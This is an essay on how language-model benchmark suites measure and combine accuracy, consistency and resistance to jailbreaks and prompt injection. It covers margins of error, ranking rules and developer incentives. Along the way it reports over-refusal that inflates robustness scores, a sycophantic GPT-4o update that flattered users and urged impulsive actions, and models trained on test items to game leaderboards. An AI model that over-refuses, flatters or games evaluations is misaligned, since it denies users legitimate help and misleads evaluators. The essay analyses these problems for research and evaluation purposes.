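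Evaluators can control for over-refusal by writing harmless requests in the same style as the attacks and counting how many the model refuses. If a model resists 99% of the attacks but refuses 40% of these harmless requests, much of its apparent robustness comes from rejecting unusual prompts. A model that resists 95% and refuses 3% would be a better choice for most companies.

Prompt injection needs a different control, because the email assistant has to follow some instructions in the messages it reads. If the user has asked it to handle routine requests and a colleague writes "please reply by Friday with the sales figures", it should reply. An assistant that ignored all instructions in emails would get a perfect security score but be nearly useless.

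Developers' results show that the controls are worth running, because attack results alone wouldn't show whether a model had also started refusing more legitimate requests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on coding tasks related to hacking, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that its over-refusal scores didn't change after training against GPT-Red.

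### How much error a low rate carries

When attacks reach a share p of n independent goals, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For an attack success rate of 2% on 500 goals, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500), or about plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 1% or 3%. A second model with a measured rate of 4% on another 500 goals would not be clearly worse, because the 2-point difference is within its margin of error of about 2.1 points. Reducing the margin on a 2% rate to half a point takes about 3,000 goals.

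Extra attempts don't reduce this margin of error, because fifty attempts at each of 500 goals still cover only 500 goals. Similar goals provide even less information, which matters for Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Even if all the attacks were independent, a rate of 2.0% would have a margin of error of 0.8 points. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by only 0.6 points, so a careful evaluator would report them as tied.

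The formula doesn't work when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. The upper limit is then about 3 ÷ n. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. This is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3%, while the measured rate without the safeguards was 3.7%. The safeguards probably helped, but the test can't show that they stop every attack.

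Even a very large test measures resistance only to the attackers who took part. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. By the same approximation, those failures put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but a more skilled attacker could have a much better chance.

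## Combining the dimensions into a ranking

A suite's publisher can report the scores for each dimension separately or combine them into a composite index that ranks the models. A composite ranking depends on the rule for combining the scores as well as on the models, as in the example of the three invented models from the start. The first row of the table gives their accuracy. Models A, B and C solve 70%, 80% and 72% of tasks in all four runs, and resist 60%, 75% and 95% of attacks, respectively.

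| Rule | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 90 | 88 | 84 | A |
| Equal average of the three scores | 73.3 | 81.0 | 83.7 | C |
| Weights of 80% for accuracy, 10% for consistency and 10% for attacks | 85.0 | 85.9 | 83.9 | B |
| Mean win rate | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | B |
| Only models that resist at least 90% of attacks | Out | Out | In | C |

### What a point is worth

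A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, so B's total under the third rule is 0.8 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 75 = 85.9. Strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another, at a rate set by the weights. One extra point of accuracy makes up for one lost point of resistance to attack when the weights are equal, and for eight lost points when the weights are 80, 10 and 10.

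If the publisher weights consistency and attacks equally, C leads when accuracy counts for less than 60% of the total, B leads from 60% to about 86%, and A leads above that. A publisher who chose the weights after seeing the scores could put any of the three first.

Equal weights also give more influence to areas that the suite splits into more columns. If a suite averages four scores, for accuracy, consistency, jailbreaks and prompt injection, the two attack scores make up half of the total. To avoid a similar problem, Rabanser and colleagues first averaged two metrics that both compare the steps an agent takes, so that the pair counts as one.

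The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and its nine tests have weights of 5%, 10% or 15%. Artificial Analysis says it is confident that no other existing metric offers a more useful overall comparison of language models. Even if that is right, a buyer who doesn't need a model for coding has little reason to give coding a quarter of the weight.

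The weights also determine how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another, even when the tests use very different units. The index's test of long office projects uses Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. To turn a rating into a score between 0 and 1, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. An extra 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points on that test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. A model would have to improve by 15 percentage points on the office-automation test, which has a weight of 5%, to gain as much. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether those two improvements are equally valuable.

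*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate exchange rates between performance and other metrics from the models' own scores. The platform, from Facebook AI and Stanford University, scored models on task performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness to typos and paraphrases. To find the rate for memory, for example, the method sorts the models by performance, divides the difference in memory saved between each neighbouring pair by their difference in performance, and averages the results. If the average is half a gigabyte per point of performance, each gigabyte saved counts as two points.

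The same method gives exchange rates for the invented models. B resists 15 points more attacks than A and is 2 points less accurate, a rate of 7.5 to 1. The rate between B and C is 5 to 1, so the average is 6.25 points of resistance for each point of accuracy. The average for consistency is 3.5. Dynaboard's default weights give half the total to performance and split the rest equally among the other dimensions. With these weights and exchange rates, B comes first with 52.7, followed by A with 52.4 and C with 50.9. Without the conversion, the same weights put C first. The exchange rates reflect the trade-offs among the models that developers have submitted, which may have little to do with how much a successful attack harms a user. They also change whenever a developer submits a new model.

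Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight because equal weights would favour useless models that are fast and small. One of their baselines always answers with the most common label, so typos never change its answer and it scores 100 for robustness. On judging the sentiment of texts, FastText, a simple older classifier, scored 53 for the task itself and the baseline scored 36. Even with the default weights, the baseline still finished just ahead overall, with 57.9 against 57.4. An attack score could similarly favour models that refuse everything.

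Dynaboard users could change the weights and see how the ranking changed. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight towards speed and memory, FastText rose from last to third among seven models. They argued that no ranking is correct for everyone, so a leaderboard should offer default weights and let readers adjust them. The profession indexes from Artificial Analysis are a more limited version of this idea, with preset weights.

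### Win rates and the other models on the list

A publisher can avoid setting exchange rates between dimensions by counting only which model did better on each. A model's mean win rate is the share of the other models it beats, averaged over the scenarios or dimensions. B beats one of the other two models on accuracy, both of them on consistency and one on attacks, so its mean win rate is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.67. HELM Lite used this rule to combine its scenarios. Liang and colleagues doubted that metrics measuring different things should be averaged, and a win rate means the same thing whatever units the metrics use. They acknowledged that a mean win rate can't be interpreted without knowing which models were compared.

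That dependence can reverse a ranking. Suppose two weak models join A, B and C. Each has 60% accuracy and solves 40% of tasks in all four runs, but resists 85% of attacks because it refuses so much. C beats both new models on every dimension, but B loses to them on attacks. C's win rate rises to 0.75 and B's stays at 0.67, so C takes first place although neither model has changed. The weighted averages of A, B and C stay the same.

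In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found many such reversals in HELM's results for the 57 MMLU subjects. They ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by their average rank on accuracy, response time and output length, which gives the same order as mean win rate. They then added one more model to each ranking. In high school world history, they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had led. Adding a model changed the order of the existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

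Win rates also don't reflect the size of a lead. C is only two points more consistent than A. If A's consistency improved from 70% to 73%, the two would swap places, with A's win rate rising from 0.33 to 0.50 and C's falling from 0.50 to 0.33. A's equally weighted average would rise by only one point.

HELM's builders stopped using mean win rate in March 2025 for both reasons. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) instead ranked 22 models by their average score over five scenarios. Four of the five already used accuracy, and the team rescaled the fifth from 1–10 to 0–1. With averaging, the ranking again depends on how much a point on one scenario should count against a point on another. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, mainly because of a high score on competition mathematics, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674 and led on two of the other scenarios. If Gemini had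 scored 2.5 percentage points lower on mathematics, it would have lost its lead.

Another rule ranks one model above a second if it wins on more of the dimensions. Only those two models' scores matter, so adding other models can't reverse their order. But the results can form a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

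The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable in general. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem covers any rule that combines three or more models' rankings on several dimensions into one overall ranking. No such rule can do all of the following for every possible pattern of results:

- Produce an order without circles.
- Put one model above another whenever every dimension does.
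- Compare two models without regard to the others on the list.
- Avoid letting one dimension decide everything.

Gordienko and colleagues point out that real results don't follow every possible pattern. Majority comparison gives a consistent order if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. The invented models fit this pattern in the order A, B, C, and majority comparison ranks them B, C, A. In HELM's results, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics fitted it in all 57 subjects. A builder would have to check whether a new attack score fits the pattern, and majority comparison would still ignore the size of C's 20-point lead over B on attacks.

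### Minimum thresholds

A model that misses a minimum threshold cannot make up for it with higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety this way in their reliability scores for agents. Their overall score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally, and it leaves out safety because averaging hides rare, severe failures. An agent that behaves well in 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the total, those catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025.

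They treat safety as a hard constraint and suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of safety and consistency before moving an agent from a trial into production. This reasoning applies at least as well to resistance to attack.

The choice of threshold can affect the ranking as much as the choice of weights. If the models that pass are ranked by accuracy, C comes first at a threshold of 90% resistance because it is the only one to pass. At 75%, B also passes and comes first. At 60%, all three pass and A comes first. A buyer can relate a threshold to a practical limit, such as how many successful attacks a month the company could tolerate, which is harder to do with a weight of 10%.

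With a threshold, small measurement errors can also decide which models qualify. If a test has 100 attack goals, a measured resistance of 90% has a margin of error of about six points. Two models that measure 88% and 92% may be equally resistant, but only the second would pass a 90% threshold, so the publisher should mark results that close to the line as borderline. The publisher also has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets per goal. Based on figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass a 90% threshold with one attempt per goal but fall far below it with 100.

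Artificial Analysis applies thresholds to individual tasks. In one of its coding tests, a code change scores zero if it fails any check marked as blocking. The index then averages task scores, so a model can still make up for a zero on other tasks.

### Why disagreement makes a ranking unstable

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) tests how much model rankings shift under changes that shouldn't matter. It covers seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. It measures each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every task ranks the models in the same order and 1 if the tasks agree no more than random rankings would. It also measures sensitivity, by searching for the irrelevant changes that reorder the models most.

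For win-rate benchmarks, they started with the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones. For averages, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random labels. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without, on average, changing their order. Making half the labels random halves the gaps, which has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight. For benchmarks that average scores, sensitivity therefore shows how much the ranking depends on the weights.

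More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by the share of model pairs that changed order, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. When they used the largest change in any one model's rank, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54%.

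These results come from a search for the worst case, which allowed a task's influence to shrink as much as a hundredfold. Ordinary disagreements over weights are much smaller. But even when the researchers let no task lose more than half its influence, 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order. Their plots also include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, and such extremes can make a correlation look stronger.

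None of the 18 benchmarks scored jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the study doesn't show how much an attack score would change a ranking. It's fairly clear that adding one would make rankings less stable, because capability only weakly predicts resistance to attack. The attack scores of the invented models put them in the opposite order from accuracy, which is much of the reason the choice of weights affects their ranking. If accuracy, consistency and attack scores all ranked them A, B, C, every set of positive weights would give that order. Under win rates, an attack score would also give weak but cautious models more chances to change the order of the top models.

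Leaving attacks out to get a steadier ranking would be a mistake. Zhang and Hardt point out that a benchmark made of copies of one task is perfectly stable but provides no more information than the single task. An attack score that ranks models differently than accuracy does is worth publishing because it adds information, though that same difference makes it hard to combine into a total. Before deciding where to report the score, a builder can measure its effect on the suite's diversity and sensitivity with *BenchBench* (2024), a software package from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

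### One number or a profile

A single score helps readers shortlist from a hundred models, since few people will compare nine columns for each. If the publisher fixes the rule for combining the dimensions before testing, a developer can't present its model's best column as the overall result. Without a total, readers would probably sort by accuracy, which gives every other dimension a weight of zero.

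The argument for publishing only a profile, with one score per dimension, is that few buyers need the total. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. The total would lead a company that wants help with office documents to underestimate the model, and one that wants help with physics to overestimate it.

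A publisher can rank some models from their profiles without using weights. If one model is at least as good as another on every dimension and better on one, no set of positive weights can put it lower. C beats the two weak newcomers on every dimension, so a publisher can safely list them below it. No model among A, B and C beats another on every dimension, so their order depends on what the reader needs. The more dimensions a suite has, the fewer models it can place below another this way.

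A general suite that keeps attack scores in separate columns can still publish a total for capabilities, preferably with adjustable weights. Readers could then set a minimum score for each kind of attack and see the remaining models ranked by capability. A company with an email assistant might set the minimum at 90%, which would leave only model C. A company that only sorts its own survey comments could set no minimum and choose model A.

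## How a missing dimension changes what developers optimise

A ranking of current models can affect the next generation. By 2025, a high leaderboard position was worth money to developers, especially from investors, according to the computer scientist Reiter (2025). A developer with limited staff and computing time therefore has a reason to focus on whatever the leading suites score. If those suites leave out resistance to attack, the developer may give it less attention than customers would want.

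### How much effort a weight attracts

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem for employees in 1991. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a strong reward for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. For example, teachers paid by test results may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

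A small calculation shows how this could work for a benchmark suite. Suppose a developer divides ten units of effort between accuracy (a) and robustness (r). The gain in each is the square root of the effort, so every extra unit adds less than the one before. The suite gives robustness a weight of w and accuracy the remaining 1 − w, and the developer maximises

(1 − w)√a + w√r, where a + r = 10.

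A little more effort adds (1 − w)/(2√a) to the total if it goes to accuracy and w/(2√r) if it goes to robustness. At the best split these are equal, which gives

r/a = (w/(1 − w))².

| Weight on robustness | Effort on robustness | Gain in robustness | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 3.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 2.91 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Because the ratio is squared, a dimension with 10% of the weight gets only 1.2% of the effort. But that effort raises robustness by 0.35 and lowers accuracy by just 0.02, so a small weight is much better than none.

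This encouraging result depends on the first bit of robustness work being the most productive. If the developer instead has to spend one unit building attack tests before robustness improves at all, and gains √(r − 1) after that, then at a weight of 10% the developer does best by spending nothing on robustness. The work is worthwhile only when the weight exceeds 25%. A suite builder could reduce the initial work by sharing attack-testing software, which might do more good than a slightly larger weight.

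The calculation also assumes that accuracy work does not improve robustness. If each unit of accuracy work also counts as a fraction s of a unit of robustness work, robustness improves by √(r + sa).

| Value of s | Robustness gain with no weight on robustness | Robustness gain with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

When s is 0.1, leaving robustness out of the suite still loses more than half of the possible gain. When s is 0.5, leaving it out makes no difference, because the developer would put all ten units into accuracy even with equal weights.

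Omitting a dimension from a benchmark suite does less harm if work on the scored dimensions also improves the omitted one. Scores on typo tests closely track accuracy, which suggests that work on accuracy also makes models much more robust to typos. Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection tracks capability only weakly. These correlations don't prove that work on accuracy caused the robustness, but they suggest that attacks are the riskier omission. Work on other dimensions could even make models more vulnerable. For example, training an email assistant to follow instructions more readily might also make it more likely to obey an attacker.

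### When the omitted property gets worse

In the calculation above, an ignored dimension fails to improve. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how it can get worse. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. The person would like more of every attribute, but limited resources make that impossible. The system keeps increasing the stated objective as long as it can.

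"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that minimum, the system could trade some of it for a further gain in the objective.

An omitted attribute's lowest possible value may still be tolerable, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's overall welfare falls below any given level. First, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must eventually make the result impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. These conditions often hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last or takes more to achieve.

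Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system to illustrate the problem. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and value the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure.

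Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and no score can go below zero. The total starts at 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The designers would see a real improvement at first, but their own objective would keep rising even after the total had fallen below its starting value.

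The comparison with language models is imperfect. The theorems concern a system that pursues one fixed objective without limit, whereas developers have several goals and eventually stop training. A model's existing defences also don't disappear just because its developer is working on something else, although they can erode, as they did between Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

The paper also suggests two remedies that suit benchmark suites. One is to require the system to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. A developer could approximate this by refusing to release a version that is easier to attack than its predecessor. The developer would have to test each version's resistance to attack but wouldn't need to compete on the result.

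The other remedy is to keep revising the objective so that it includes whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this leads to steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the objective is revised. Changing a suite's dimensions once a year may be too slow when developers release models every few months.

### What OpenAI's launch tests missed

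In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It agreed with users excessively and flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during training, the company scores a model's replies with several reward signals and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

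Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly for harm by malicious users, and tried the update on a small number of customers. None of these evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.

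The test results generally looked good, and the customers who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the customers' reactions and launched the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

This is close to what Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. Users' ratings were easy to count and became part of the reward, while sycophancy was not scored separately in training or at launch. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' doubts. It already tested for attacks, but the omission was unrelated to them. A developer can therefore take malicious users seriously and still miss a failure in ordinary conversation.

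However, the test was missing from OpenAI's own evaluations, so the case can't show what a public suite would have changed. OpenAI's explanation is also an early assessment of several changes made together, and we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly.

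### Training for a public ranking

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. Visitors to the site type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model before release, including 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4.

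Private testing can raise a score without improving the model. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points. Four other models ranked between them. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points too high by chance.

LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent. A developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from luck, though. LMArena's better argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, and luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. The company estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking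 towards zero as more votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a much larger advantage, but it is hard to rely on. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. As LMArena notes, the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

LMArena also says that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, and that every developer may test several versions if there is capacity. Willison found an earlier form of this reply disappointing, because developers could still choose which version to release after seeing all the scores, and the public never saw the other scores. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collects 2,000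 new votes.

Choosing the luckiest version affects only the published score. To test the effect of training for the ranking, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each copy on MMLU.

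| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on Arena-style prompts but didn't improve MMLU scores. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. The results also suggest that other abilities suffered little, since the copy with 70% Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge that models learn during pretraining, which the experiment didn't change. Calibration or resistance to attack might have been more likely to decline, and the experiment measured neither.

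LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because a language model does the judging. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's rankings. But a correlation among earlier models may not hold for models trained on Arena data, so the experiment is better evidence about performance on Arena-style prompts than about the exact effect on the ranking.

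Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's ranking that differed from the one people could download. The Decoder (2025) reports that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reports.

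In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argues that helping developers satisfy millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". It often is, since most people are better off with answers they like. But customers also seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a suite that includes preference votes needs to score other dimensions too.

Both sides in the dispute have a stake in it. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models* that eight of the paper's 13 authors had ties to Cohere, whose latest model ranked 19th in the Arena, and that LMArena had just become a for-profit company.

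### When developers can game the score

Adding a missing dimension helps only if developers have to improve the property to improve the score. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* shows how badly this can fail when the test items are public. The researchers trained small, old models directly on the test questions and answers of HELM Lite. One of them, a version of BART with 69 million parameters, was trained on nine of the ten scenarios and beat the best leaderboard score on all nine. On the tenth, OpenBookQA, it scored 0%, compared with 97.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

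Training on a single scenario gave the same pattern. The small BART model reached 89.7% on MMLU after training on its test set, but scored below 3% on each of the other nine scenarios.

The researchers built these models to cheat, so the study shows that cheating is possible, not that developers do it. A company would struggle to sell a model that fails every question outside the test. The greater danger is a capable model whose developer has used some test items, because its other results would look normal. The study didn't test calibration, fairness or toxicity, but developers could cheat in the same way on a fixed set of published attacks.

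A new dimension can do more harm than good if developers can game it. Suppose the earlier developer has ten units of effort and equal weights on accuracy and robustness, and that one unit spent training on the published attacks raises the robustness score as much as four units spent on real robustness. The developer then does best by spending eight units on the published attacks and two on accuracy. The robustness score rises by 5.66, but real robustness doesn't improve, and the gain in accuracy falls from 3.16 to 1.41. With a weight of 10% on robustness, the gain in accuracy would fall only to 3.09. A builder who can't prevent gaming should therefore keep the weight low or leave the score out of the total.

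The researchers recommend adding private or regularly changing tests, but questions that change can still be predictable. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they collected in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular in the Arena. A robustness test needs new kinds of attack from time to time, since a reworded attack may be easy to anticipate.

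### Separating the effect of a benchmark from other pressures

If a general suite adds a prompt injection score and the leading models resist more attacks a year later, the suite may have caused the improvement, but customers, a damaging incident or a new law could also have caused it. For example, OpenAI introduced sycophancy tests after its own monitoring and users' complaints revealed a problem, and it did not credit a public benchmark in its account.

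Developers also work on resistance to attack even though general indexes give it no weight, as Anthropic's published prompt injection results and OpenAI's training against GPT-Red show. Benchmark weights are therefore not their only incentive.

The w in the effort calculation therefore has to include every pressure on the developer. Suppose half of a developer's incentive comes from a general index that ignores robustness, and half from customers and regulators who give robustness a weight of 20%. The combined weight is 10%, and robustness gets 0.12 units of effort. If the index then gives robustness a weight of 10%, the combined weight rises to 15% and the effort to 0.30 units. The change in the index would more than double the work on robustness, even though most of the combined weight would still come from customers and regulators.

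None of the cases above measures that difference for a real developer. Singh and colleagues show how a developer can train for the Arena, but not what Meta or Google would have built if the Arena had never existed. Similarly, the timing of AA-Omniscience doesn't establish whether Google would have reached its lower hallucination rate without that benchmark.

A before-and-after comparison would be more informative if it included a dimension that the suite didn't add. The figures here are invented.

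| Dimension | Attacks resisted before | Attacks resisted a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, added to the suite | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Jailbreaks, not added | 70% | 82% | 12 points |

The suite added eight points if customers, incidents and laws affected both dimensions equally. The evaluator would have to use attacks that developers had never seen, because otherwise the eight points might come from gaming the score. The assumption of equal effects could also be wrong if, for example, a serious prompt injection incident led the publisher to add the score and developers to fix the problem.

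A publisher could avoid that difficulty with a lottery. It would prepare tests for, say, eight new dimensions, publish four chosen at random this year, and measure all eight privately. Outside pressures would be no more likely to favour the published dimensions than the unpublished ones. With eight dimensions, the experiment could detect only a large effect, and developers might prepare early for the tests they expected next. Still, the publisher would get some evidence for little more than the cost of tests it already planned to build.

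Developers' internal records could provide more direct evidence. If a team moved computing time to training against attacks soon after a suite's maintainers announced a new score, and cited the score as the reason, the benchmark's influence would be fairly clear. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch is similarly useful because it identifies the results the company weighed and the doubts it set aside.

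Researchers could also study the effect of dropping a dimension by checking whether calibration improved more slowly after HELM Lite stopped scoring it in December 2023. But earlier and later models would be hard to compare, because many later ones don't expose the token probabilities that HELM used to measure calibration.

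## Stating what the scores cover and what they leave out

Readers can allow for a missing dimension only if they know it is missing. A word such as "reliable" in an announcement can hide the omission even when the developer has published every score accurately.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Suppose a company announces that its assistant is "90% reliable". That figure could come from any of four tests.

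| Meaning | Test behind the 90% | What the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | Share of all runs that end correctly | One request in ten fails |
| Right every time | Share of tasks solved in all four runs | One task in ten fails at least once |
| Steady under rewording | Share of questions that get the same answer in every version | The answer may be wrong every time |
| Resistant to attack | Share of attack goals that the attacker never reaches in 50 attempts | One goal in ten falls, and ordinary accuracy could be anything |

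The second claim is stronger than the first. A model that solves 90% of its tasks in all four runs has an average accuracy between 90% and 97.5%, because it failed each remaining task at least once. The last two claims put no limit on accuracy.

According to the Princeton comment to NIST, "Valid and Reliable" is the base for all other trustworthiness characteristics in NIST's general framework for AI risk. Princeton's reliability scores leave out attacks, so two careful organisations can use "reliable" for different sets of tests.

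### Two claims from 2026

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware suggested that a low hallucination score could help Google sell Gemini 4 Carbon to governments and institutions. The score comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark in which models answer factual questions without search tools and are invited to say when they don't know the answer.

AA-Omniscience scores how well a model answers from memory when it is allowed to abstain. A ministry would more likely give the model its own documents and ask for a summary. A model that says "I don't know" at the right times may also summarize documents carefully, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test that, or what happens if someone plants a false instruction in a document. A buyer who needs summaries should ask for a summarization test.

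The second claim is a headline in The Decoder, which suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser. "Solved" is a reasonable description of the test result, since no attack in the 129 browser scenarios got past Anthropic's additional safeguards. It is a poor description of the model, because the test didn't cover jailbreaks and a company that runs the model in its own software may not have those safeguards. Such a company should look at the higher rate measured without them.

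To trace either claim, a reader must go from the headline to the test, then to the test's prompt, settings and sample. Few buyers will do this, and none can if the developer hasn't published the details.

### What developers publish

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for social impact evaluations in 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and in 248 sources from after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They covered seven dimensions, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, and scored the detail of each report from 0 to 3: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results.

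Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found the sources. They searched for third-party work on each dimension, so they found a paper on bias because it covered bias, whereas a launch report got a zero for every dimension it omitted. The comparison shows that third parties explain their tests well, but not that they test most models on most dimensions.

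Launch reports alone seem to include even less. The study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models, give about 0.56 across all 186 models. The 0.77 figure may be higher because it also includes material that developers published later. Combining the quarterly figures by year shows where reporting has declined.

| Dimension | 2022 (17 models) | January to September 2025 (47 models) |
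|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.24 |

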